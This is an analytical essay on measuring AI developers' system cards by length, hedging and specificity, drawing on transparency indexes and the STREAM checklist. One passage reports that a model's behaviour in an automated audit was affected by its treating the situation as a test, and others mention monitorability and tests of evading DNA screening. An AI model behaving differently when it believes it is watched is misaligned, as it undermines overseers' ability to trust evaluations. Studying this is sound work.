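Length clearly affects detail in the shortest accounts. Meta's Llama 4 card devoted a single page to frontier risks, and the Future of Life Institute rated that page's detail as minimal on the topics it covered. Among developers that report test results, the relationship between length and detail is much weaker. In July 2025 the institute rated Google's three-page account of its cybersecurity tests as highly detailed and OpenAI's eight-page account as moderately detailed. On scheming and misalignment, it gave the same "high" rating to 30 pages from Anthropic and to two pages each from Google and OpenAI.

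The three-step scale used for these ratings cannot distinguish a good two-page summary from a 30-page study, and the institute gave Google credit for details in linked papers. Still, the ratings show that a short passage can include the sample sizes, human baselines and thresholds a reader needs, especially if the developer has published its method elsewhere.

The most recent edition of the index is consistent with this. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, a panel of seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents up to June 3 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Each expert graded the companies from A to F in each area against absolute standards, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first overall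 with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Risk assessment is the area that depends most on what companies put in their cards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for it, with OpenAI slightly ahead because it ran a wider set of tests and used outside testers. Anthropic's 244-page card for Mythos Preview had been out for nearly two months when the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the extra length did not lead to a better grade. The comparison is imperfect because the area also covers bug bounties and independent reviews, and because the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, which hides how much they disagreed. A checklist of specific disclosures, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, comes closer to measuring information.

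Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws. A critic objected that only seven of the system card's 244 pages, or 3%, addressed the claim that the model was too dangerous to release. The rest covered topics such as honesty, the model's responses to a repetitive prompt and an analysis by a psychologist.

The objection is fair as a point about emphasis, because the decision to withhold a model is the most consequential claim in such a card, and readers should be able to find the evidence without searching through hundreds of pages. It is weaker as a reason to doubt the claim. Cybersecurity took up only 12 of the June card's 317 pages and 14 of the September card's 212, so a small share is normal for Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers also published evidence outside the card. The 2026 index cites a separate work by Carlini and colleagues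 for the finding that the model discovered thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. Seven pages are also enough to report a decisive experiment. A better test of the complaint would be to list what an outsider needs to judge the claim, such as how many flaws the model found, how many of them people had confirmed and how earlier models did on the same task, and check which of these the seven pages include.

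The same approach works for gaps in long passages. In the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts from its automated behavioural audit showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected its behaviour, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) pointed out that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changes as a result, or even whether it gets better or worse. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount the model's good results in the audit, however long the discussion is.

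The June card had five pages on experiments in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, which is one way to obtain such an estimate. The September card has no heading for those experiments, though its four pages on the model's internal workings could still cover them. Four headings in the June contents list named the UK AI Security Institute, whose tests had produced some of that card's least flattering results, but none in the September list did. The institute may not have tested the later model, or Anthropic may have reported its findings under other headings. An analyst can find out by searching the September card for the institute's name, which is more useful than refining the page count.

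## Measuring hedged language

Page counts don't measure how firmly a developer stands behind its claims. Researchers have measured hedging in other documents by counting words from a list, sorting those words into types, and rating the strength of individual claims. All of these methods produce errors on system cards. For example, counting words from a ready-made list gives 17 hedges in the summary of Anthropic's September 2026 card, but Anthropic is clearly expressing doubt in only one of them.

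### Counting words from a list

The simplest method is to search the text for words such as "may", "possibly" and "approximately", and divide by the length of the text:

hedges per 1,000 words = 1,000 × (matches ÷ total words)

A card of 97,000 words with 970 matches would score 10.

The best-known word lists for company reports come from *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011). Researchers had been using a Harvard dictionary built for psychology and sociology, which worked badly on business documents. In 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008, almost three-quarters of the words it classed as negative, such as "tax", "cost" and "liability", were not negative in a business context. In one mining company's report, the word "mine" accounted for over a quarter of the negative count.

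Loughran and McDonald examined every word that appeared in at least 5% of the reports and judged how companies usually meant it. Two of the resulting lists are useful for measuring hedging: 285 uncertainty words, such as "approximate", "depend" and "fluctuate", and 27 weak modals, such as "could", "might" and "possibly". On average, reports contained 12.0 uncertainty words and 4.3 weak modals per 1,000 words. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* gives the year each word was added to a list, so analysts should record which edition they used.

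Two choices in the 2011 study also suit system cards. The researchers left out tables and exhibits because those often contain standard wording. For example, a certificate that most companies had to attach includes "untrue" and "fraud" regardless of the company's condition. The researchers also made their word lists long, because managers who knew of a short list could avoid the words on it. Similarly, a developer that wanted to look confident could easily delete every "may" from its system card.

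Their weighting formula would not work on system cards. To stop a few common words from dominating, it multiplies a dampened count of each word by log(N ÷ df), where N is the number of documents and df is the number that contain the word. This is sensible with 50,000 reports, but almost every full system card will contain "may". N ÷ df would then be close to 1, its logarithm would be close to 0, and the most common hedge in English would nearly drop out of the score. With a few dozen cards, it is better to use the plain rate and publish the number of matches for each word, so that readers can see which words are behind a trend.

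Another set of words comes from a 2010 competition. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes how 23 teams built software to find uncertain statements in biology papers and Wikipedia articles. Linguists had already marked the hedge cues in those texts, which are the words or phrases that make a statement uncertain. Typical cues were "may", "suggest", "likely" and "or". A sentence with at least one cue counted as uncertain.

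Another measure is the share of sentences that contain a hedge. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* used 213 of the competition's cues and found a share of 65% for an average compliance report. In the competition's texts, the share was between 16% and 23%. Some of the gap may come from words like "or", which are common in legal writing and often don't express doubt. The share also tends to rise with sentence length, because a sentence of 50 words has more chances to contain a cue than one of ten.

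The competition showed that hedges are much easier to find in some kinds of writing than in others. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the best program scored 86.4 on biology papers and 60.2 on Wikipedia, where it missed nearly half of the uncertain sentences. Vague wording on Wikipedia is more varied and includes phrases such as "some people claim" or "it is known". System cards combine laboratory reporting with a company's more general description of itself, so a program that works well on the test results could do worse on the introduction.

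### Sorting hedges by type

A single total can hide a rise in one kind of hedge and a fall in another. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* therefore counted words in four separate bands, in answers where AI models defended their own moral judgments against critical questions.

| Band | Examples from the list |
|---|---|
| Epistemic modals (possibility) | might, may, perhaps, could, seems |
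| First-person doubt | I think, I believe, uncertain, unclear |
| Contrast | however, although, whereas |
| Frequency and scope | somewhat, often, usually, generally |

Two AI judges scored how well each answer supported its claims. The poorly supported answers had 13.4 epistemic modals per 1,000 words, and the others had 8.8. Length differed little, with medians of 738 words in the weakest group and 767 in the strongest. Words of contrast were slightly more common in answers that gave poor grounds for individual claims, but less common in answers whose overall defence was inadequate. The researchers suggested that "however" can introduce either a retreat from one's own claim or a serious reply to someone else's. Adding the four bands together would have hidden these differences.

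The bands need some editing before anyone applies them to system cards. Companies write "we believe", which the search for "I believe" would miss. The list includes "uncertain" but not "uncertainty", and it has no entry for "probably", "likely" or "appears". The researchers warned that their program could not distinguish possibility from permission in "may", or possibility from ability in "could", so they treated the modal rate as an upper limit on real hedging.

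### Rating the strength of each claim

The third approach replaces the list with a human or language model reader. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS 120B. The model read journal articles in full, identified the main result, and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the abstract, discussion and conclusion each claimed it. Asking for the main result first made it less likely that the three ratings would refer to different claims. The analysis covered only articles with all three ratings, about 14,000 from eight journals. In six of the journals, claims were rated weakest in the discussion.

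The same comparison would be useful for system cards, because far more people read the summary than the body. But Thelwall's method gives one rating per section, so a single rating would cover all 119 pages of the alignment section in Anthropic's June card. The ratings may also depend on the subject, not just the wording. The model gave the highest scores to journals with formal mathematical or technical content, and Thelwall thought it might have used the topic as a cue. A model that rates system cards could treat everything about biological weapons as uncertain. Thelwall did not check the ratings against human judgments, because the study was about how models interpret papers, but an analyst who wants to know how people would interpret a card needs that check.

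Human coders have trouble with fine distinctions too. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied how clinicians edited medical notes drafted by AI. Three reviewers classified 536 hedging terms, labelling 386 as making a statement less certain, 46 as making it more certain and 104 as neutral. Their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good but means they disagreed about a fair number of terms, even with no context to interpret.

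The most common swap that Zhou and colleagues found was from "likely" to "possibly", which clinicians made 71 times. A hedge count would not detect this change because both words are hedges. The three-way scheme would normally not detect it either, because the label "less certain" fits both. But "possibly has pneumonia" is a weaker claim than "likely has pneumonia", so a scale of claim strength needs several steps between certain and unknown to capture the difference.

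For system cards, the most useful version of this approach is to split a passage into separate claims and mark each one as hedged or not:

hedged share = hedged claims ÷ all claims

This has two advantages over a word count. It does not depend on sentence length, and it counts three hedges on one claim only once. But coders have to agree on where one claim ends and the next begins, and on which claims a hedge covers. The 2010 competition had a separate task for finding what a hedge covers, and the best program scored only 57.3 out of 100, although the scoring required an exact match. A person will usually do better, but a real example below shows that even a careful reader can be unsure.

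### Calibrated and evasive hedges

A hedge is calibrated if it matches the strength of the evidence and shows the reader what the developer does not know, and evasive if it only protects the developer from being wrong. Only evasive hedges are a reason for complaint, but both kinds may use the same words. *Measuring AI Accountability* also searched for explicit concessions, such as "on reflection", and found none in 96.7% of the answers. It concluded that word counts could not distinguish justified qualification from evasion.

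The study of compliance checkers offers a better test. It holds that a good report should state its current conclusion, identify the unresolved fact, and explain how the conclusion would change once that fact is known. A coder can check whether each hedge in a system card comes with these three things. I would also have the coder check whether the developer acted on its doubt, for example by adding a safeguard.

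Anthropic's September card has both kinds of hedge. One test measured whether the model could design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic wrote that it was "not confident" that differences between models' scores would translate into differences in real-world success, because the automatic grader can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would not. Readers can therefore judge how much weight to give the scores and what a better test would need to fix.

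Another hedge in the same part of the card is less informative. Anthropic tested a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and it still refused or underperformed on "a small fraction" of the biology tasks. Refusals can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic wrote that "we believe it does not significantly impact the conclusions of this section". It referred to a similar finding in the previous card, but didn't give the size of the fraction or estimate the effect in this one. This hedge is closer to evasive, although an honest tester in a hurry could easily have written it.

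### A worked count on one summary

The executive summary of the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has about 1,400 words. Applying the four bands exactly as published gives 17 matches, or 12 per 1,000 words: ten for frequency and scope, four for contrast, three for epistemic modals and none for first-person doubt.

Hardly any of these are hedges in the ordinary sense. Seven of the ten frequency words are "often", in statements such as the one that the model declines to answer factual questions "less often than Mythos 5". Those are reports of measurements. The four words of contrast ("however" and "though", twice each) join two findings without weakening either. The three modals show the other common errors:

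- **Ability.** Anthropic writes that the model "could meaningfully help someone" make a known weapon. Here "could" describes what the model is able to do, and it makes the statement more alarming.
- **Reported speech.** The model "often notes that it may answer positively only because" of its training. The doubt is the model's, and Anthropic is only passing it on.
- **Real doubt.** Anthropic takes some test results as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". This is the one modal that does what the analyst is looking for.

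The summary never uses "may" to express permission, but the body has a similar use where Anthropic explains that for some models "we may omit some high-effort forms of investigation". Here "may" reserves an option and does not express doubt.

The list also misses at least three sentences in the summary that express doubt without using any word from the four bands. Anthropic holds its judgment on chemical and biological weapons "with some uncertainty", attributes a change of risk rating to "increased uncertainty", and calls one test result "inconclusive" because the test "appears saturated", meaning the scores have reached the top of its range.

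The first two of those phrases are in the paragraph on catastrophic risks, which has 195 words without its heading. The table compares that paragraph with this invented disclaimer: "Like all language models, this model may generate harmful content. Outputs may be inaccurate, and users should review them before relying on them."

| Measure | Risk paragraph | Invented disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 195 | 23 |
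| Matches from the four bands | 1 ("could") | 2 ("may" twice) |
| Matches per 1,000 words | 5 | 87 |
| The same rate with "uncertainty" added to the list | 15 | 87 |
| The same rate with "risk" and "risks" added as well | 46 | 87 |

A rate based on 23 words is very unstable, but disclaimers are often short, and a card with many of them would score high. The last row shows how subject matter can raise a count. The paragraph contains "risk" or "risks" six times, once in the title of another document, and never to express doubt. Frequent mention of risk might be a sign of caution in a company report, but risk is the topic of a system card. Loughran and McDonald designed their uncertainty list around imprecision in general, not only risk, so an analyst who borrows it should check for such words and remove them before counting.

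Coding by hand gives a clearer picture. The paragraph can be split into ten claims.

| Claim in the risk paragraph | Hedged? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic tested the model's risk in several areas | No |
| The model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon | Yes, "with some uncertainty" |
| It cannot replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon | Yes, the same phrase |
| Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 | No |
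| The risk from automated AI research is low | No |
| The model is well below Anthropic's human researchers | No |
| Its effect on the speed of research is in line with current trends | No |
| METR's findings are consistent with this | No |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, no longer very low | Yes, "increased uncertainty" |
| The reason for the change is recent incidents in cybersecurity tests | No |

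Three of the ten claims are hedged, a share of 30%. If phrases such as "we assess" counted as hedges, the claim about automated AI research would join them and the share would be 40%. Another coder might split the sentence on novel weapons in two. The disclaimer makes two claims, both hedged, so its share is 100%. (Its advice to review outputs is an instruction.)

The hedges in the two texts also differ in quality. Anthropic gives a reason for its doubt about misalignment, states which way the rating moved, and names the report with the full argument. It gives no reason in the summary for its doubt about weapons, but says it responded by releasing the model with the same biological safeguards as before. The disclaimer gives no rate, cause or consequence, so a reader cannot tell whether to expect harmful content once a day or once a year.

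It is unclear whether "this judgment" in the sentence on uncertainty refers to the preceding judgment about known weapons, the one about novel weapons, or both. The table above assumes that the hedge covers both. In the body, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold for known weapons, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they did. But it has "determined" that the model does not cross the threshold for novel weapons. The body is therefore less certain than the summary about known weapons and more certain about novel ones.

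The evidence in the card supports some doubt about both. On two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considered any score above 0.80 notable, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. But it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens in the DNA screening test. Anthropic's conclusion that the model "may cross" the threshold for known weapons fairly describes these mixed results. The threshold for novel weapons depends on whether the model can substitute for scarce experts. In one exercise, biologists without specialist training in plant disease used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop pathogen. Graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of specialists, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. But no expert in the weapons tests rated the model's help as equal to a world-leading specialist's. "Some uncertainty" seems to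 describe this evidence better than "determined".

### Comparing an early card with a recent one

This comparison is only an illustration, because it uses one statement from each card and the statements concern different abilities. In 2023, OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources unaided. In the September 2026 summary, Anthropic wrote that its model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Neither statement contains a hedge from the four bands, but a hand count gives two in OpenAI's statement and none in Anthropic's.

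The difference in confidence between the two cards may reflect a difference in evidence. OpenAI relied on a preliminary evaluation by one outside group, whereas Anthropic had its own tests, internal measures of its research speed, and separate testing by METR. More evidence should produce firmer statements, so a fall in hedging between the two cards would not be a sign of dishonesty unless the evidence had stayed the same.

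Comparing statements by one developer on one topic is safer. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic summarised its assessment of Fable 5 as "very low alignment risk", without a hedge. The September summary added a hedge but also raised the rating for Fable 5.1, so the extra hedging did not make the risk sound smaller.

A published count of hedges across successive system cards does not seem to exist yet. Someone producing one could start with the executive summaries and the sections on catastrophic risk, which recur from card to card. They would remove quoted model output, tables and sample prompts, then count hedges in the remaining text using an edited word list. Two people would then code the claims in a random sample of passages, with model names and dates hidden so that they could not tell which year each passage came from. If the word counts and the hand codes moved in different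 directions, the hand codes would be more trustworthy. Hedging in scientific papers has also changed over the years, so a trend in the cards would need to be compared with that change before attributing it to the developers.

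## Measuring how specific the disclosures are

A system card can be long and confidently worded but give readers nothing to check. Researchers have measured specificity by scoring documents against a fixed list of items, by searching them for keywords and section headings, and by counting the names, numbers and dates in them. Fixed lists take the most work and give the most useful results. The best-known evidence that AI developers have become less open comes from one such list, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. About two-thirds of that fall is due to a change in which companies the researchers scored.

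### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people build products on. Since October 2023, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and several other universities have scored the companies that make these models on transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) is the third edition and scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

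Each indicator comes with notes on what earns the point and an example of a good answer. For the size of the training data, the example gives 3 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) and separate figures for images and audio. There are no half points, so an answer that just misses the standard scores the same as no answer.

Two members of the team separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. The 89.4% slightly overstates their reliability, because scorers who awarded points at random, at the average rate before companies responded (about 31%), would have agreed on 57% of decisions. Corrected for chance, their agreement was about 0.75, close to the 0.72 that the reviewers of hedges in medical notes achieved.

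The team then sent each company its draft scores. On average, companies clarified or corrected 18.9 entries and gained 9.7 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the final scores therefore depend partly on how much effort a company's staff put into answering.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second with 72, followed by AI21 with 66. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

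These scores cover everything a company discloses, including its website, its privacy policy and the report it prepares for the index. A company can earn points for publishing its organisation chart, water use or whistleblower policy, which readers wouldn't expect in a system card. The 14 indicators on capabilities, risks and safeguards built into the model match a system card's contents most closely. Adding up their published scores gives a different picture from the totals.

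| Developer | All 100 indicators | 14 on capabilities, risks and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 8 |
| Google | 41 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8 |
| Meta | 31 | 3 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 |

Anthropic scores 11 points higher than OpenAI overall, but the two are level on the 14 indicators about subjects a system card covers. OpenAI scores lower than Google overall but has twice as many points on these indicators. Fourteen indicators are too few for fine distinctions, but they are a better starting point than the total score for studying system cards.

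### One sentence, two judgments

Near the start of the Claude 4 card, Anthropic describes the training data in one sentence. It lists public information from the internet up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. Willison called this "the expected vague description of the training data". The same sentence earned Anthropic a point in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which explains each of the company's scores.

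The scorers and Willison were judging different things. The scorers give the point for disclosing which methods the company used to acquire data, such as crawling the web, licensing, using customers' data or paying people to write new material. Anthropic's sentence covers these, so the point is fair. Willison wanted to know what was in the data, and the sentence identifies no supplier, website or quantity. The scorers largely agreed with him on the indicators that require those details.

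| Indicator | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of acquiring data | 1 | The sentence covers the main methods |
| Web crawler and how to opt out | 1 | Other Anthropic pages identify the crawler, ClaudeBot, and explain how to block it |
| Largest sources of user data | 0 | It is unclear which products the data came from |
| Methods of processing data | 0 | The list may be incomplete |
| Size of the data | 0 | Anthropic treats it as proprietary |

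In all, Anthropic earned three of the 12 points for data acquisition and none of the five for data properties. An analyst could make the card look transparent about training data by quoting only the first row, or secretive by quoting only the last.

Anthropic wrote that it had used several processing methods, "including deduplication and classification". The scorers gave this disclosure a zero partly because "including" leaves open whether there were others. A hedge count would miss that word, although it determines whether a reader can treat the list as complete.

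The sentence is also only partly boilerplate. Most of it would fit any large developer with the names and date changed, but the claim that Anthropic used data only from users who had opted in was a commitment readers could hold the company to.

Many of Anthropic's zeros come with the same explanation, that the information is proprietary and withholding it protects competitive advantages. Wan and colleagues counted this statement under 27 of the 100 indicators. Amazon acknowledged withholding information under 33 and Google under 30. Google sometimes gave a more specific reason, for example that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its approach. The scorers normally gave no point for a refusal, whether the reason was general or specific. Someone coding system cards should still record these refusals separately from silence, because an admission confirms that the developer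 left the information out deliberately.

### How much of the 2025 fall is real?

Three things changed between editions of the index: the companies, the indicators and the way the team gathered evidence.

| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the evidence | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The research team, from public sources | The original 100 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports written for the index | The same 100 | 58 |
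| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the team for the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 40.69 |

The new method contributed a lot to the 21-point rise in the average score in 2024. Companies could now use their reports to the index to publish facts they had never made public, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. This gave the public new information, but it came from sending companies a questionnaire and would not have shown up in their system cards.

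The 2025 drop is harder to interpret. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and six of those also appear in the first edition.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67 to 75 | 66 | less than 10 down |
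| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

AI21 has a range because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results, reports only that the company's score fell by less than ten points. Whatever the exact figure, the nine companies' average fell from about 55 to about 49, a drop of five or six points, compared with the headline drop of 17. The rest of the headline drop comes from the other companies. The five that left after 2024 had averaged in the low to mid 60s, and the four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5.

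Even the five or six points may not reflect a change in behaviour, because the companies were scored on largely different criteria. Wan and colleagues deliberately raised the standard for some indicators. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point by clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. Under the new rules, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. Other changes made points easier to get. For example, a company that did not know its energy use could now earn the point by saying so and identifying the supplier that knew.

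The change in evidence gathering mattered most for Mistral and Anthropic. Both wrote their own reports in 2024, but the research team wrote the first drafts in 2025. Reports that the team prepared scored about half as high as those that companies prepared, partly because outsiders cannot find what a company has never published, and perhaps also because companies that decline to write a report are more secretive to begin with. Mistral's 37-point fall may also reflect a change of model, since the team scored an open-weights model, which anyone could download, in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. Anthropic's five-point fall is small enough that the changes in method could explain all of it.

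Meta and OpenAI provide better evidence of a real decline, because each wrote its own report in both years. Wan and colleagues also compared what companies disclosed under the nine unchanged indicators, and found that some facts were no longer disclosed.

| Company | Item | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Provider of computing power | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
| AI21 Labs | Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Nothing |
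| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7.38 million hours on H100 chips, without the number of chips |

Meta also listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it restricted in Llama 2, but did not do so for Llama 4. These examples show real losses, but nine indicators cannot account for falls of 14 and 29 points. Rescoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators would show how much of each fall remains.

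A yes-or-no score doesn't change when an answer loses detail but still meets the standard. In 2024 AI21 reported training a model on 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025 it reported using about 1,500 processors in all, roughly 60% of them from Nvidia. The second answer is less precise, but AI21 kept the point.

Over the longer period, however, the average score of the six companies in all three editions rose, from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025. Meta and OpenAI had the top two scores of the six in 2023 but the bottom two in 2025.

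Of the companies the team contacted, 74% agreed to write a report in 2024, but only 30% (seven of 23) did in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. This drop does not depend on the indicators. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

### STREAM, a checklist for dangerous-capability tests

The transparency index covers a whole company, so it can give only a point or two to the tests on which a release decision depends. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for the passages that report those tests. It applies to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions) that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, nonprofits and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups.

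| Group | Example of what a card should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Test construction and grading | How many questions there are, and how the grading works |
| Elicitation (getting the model to do its best) | Which safeguards were active during the test |
| Performance | How uncertain the scores are, and how many runs they come from |
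| Baselines | How human experts did on the same test, and who they were |
| Interpretation | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so fewer than 28 apply to any one test. A card can satisfy a criterion fully, partially or not at all. Detail about weapons tests can be dangerous, so McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold sensitive material if an independent body has seen it and confirms this in the card. They also stress that the checklist rates the reporting, not the test. A badly designed benchmark could score well if the developer described all its faults.

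Three of the same researchers then applied the checklist to OpenAI's card for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and the June 2025 version of Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). OpenAI's card at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's satisfied 11 of 23 for its best-documented test, and Google's satisfied 5 of 19. The Claude 4 card is much longer than OpenAI's, but its best account of a biology benchmark was no more complete than OpenAI's account of the protocols test.

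The gaps that Reed and colleagues found changed what a reader would conclude:

- **Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One comparison was rough, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.
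- **o3.** OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. It had used a version with one correct answer per question. On the harder version, where a model must pick every correct answer, the test's makers measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1.
- **Claude Opus 4.** Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example. A reader could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

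OpenAI's virology result included a number, the name of the test and the answer format, so it would look specific on almost any automatic measure. However, the disclosure left out the possibility that the chosen format had hidden an improvement.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly satisfied by one or more of the three cards, and eight of those were fully satisfied. No card even partly satisfied the remaining seven. None included a sample question, a full account of how testers tried to get the model's best performance, or a statement of which results would have led to a different conclusion. The last omission matters most for a release decision. Anthropic published a threshold for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted developers to explain how several results together would change the risk rating.

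Two analysts usually scored each test separately, and all three researchers then resolved disagreements in a meeting, occasionally by vote. Only one analyst made the first assessment of Google's card. The researchers also sent the results to the companies for comment. Reed and colleagues expected that reasonable people applying the same rules would disagree with some of their scores.

The low scores are a baseline for later cards. They do not show that developers ignored STREAM, because the cards came out between April and June 2025, before it existed. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, but three cards from one spring cannot establish a trend. Scoring the 2026 cards on the same criteria would test that impression.

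### Searching for keywords and section headings

Scoring by hand is slow, so researchers who study large numbers of cards often search for words or headings, as in the study of 32,111 Hugging Face cards. This works only if the search covers the wording that developers use, which varies widely. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed the documentation of five frontier models and 100 Hugging Face cards and found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 headings, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licence information under eight. Someone who searched only for "Intended use" could wrongly report that a card had no such section because the developer had given it another name.

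Mamirov and colleagues then coded how deeply each of the 100 cards covered 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of cards covered the model's architecture, test scores and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, though often superficially. About 20% covered interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. This coding takes little effort and improves on a keyword search because it distinguishes a section with one sentence from a section with results.

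The team also automated the scoring with a program that searches the web for documentation on each topic. Three language models then vote on whether the coverage is detailed, superficial or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Nearly half the marks are for safety evaluation and critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. Models lost the most marks on deceptive behaviour, followed by hallucinations and child safety.

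xAI's score of about 80% looks wrong. It is level with Anthropic's, but xAI tied for last on the transparency index with 14 out of 100. Part of the difference arises because the index team scored Grok 3, which had no card, whereas Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the later Grok 4.1. The index also gives a third of its points for training data, computing power and other inputs, about which xAI disclosed almost nothing. But a score of 80% for 2025 is still hard to reconcile with other evidence. The Future of Life Institute found only three pages of frontier-risk results in the card for Grok 4, and Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, described Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. The language models may have counted brief mentions as detailed coverage.

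Wan and colleagues tested this kind of automation by having an AI agent gather evidence on six companies alongside their own team. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on eight. It was best at finding facts scattered across many web pages and worst on training data and computing power, which required close reading of a few documents. It also returned material that looked relevant but was not, and telling the difference often took an expert. A system card is a single long document that needs close reading, so a person would need to check an agent's scores.

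### Why a keyword is weak evidence

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card, and 75.2% had fields on safety. They searched the cards for safety terms based on a list of risks from NIST, the US standards agency. They found terms about information security in 288 cards, about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in 256, and about harmful bias in 183.

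The number of safety terms in a card depended mainly on who made the model. Cards from Meta and Google had many, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. This is probably because developers reuse their own text, so a company that releases 20 models may publish nearly the same safety section 20 times. An average over the 500 cards, about 96 of which are for Qwen models, therefore mostly reflects a few companies' habits. It can rise just because a company with a long template releases more models.

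Chae and colleagues also found that safety sections often relied on general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content". These warnings did not explain how the developer had tested for the problem, what failures it had seen or under what conditions the safeguards stopped working. A keyword search scores such a warning the same as a page of test results.

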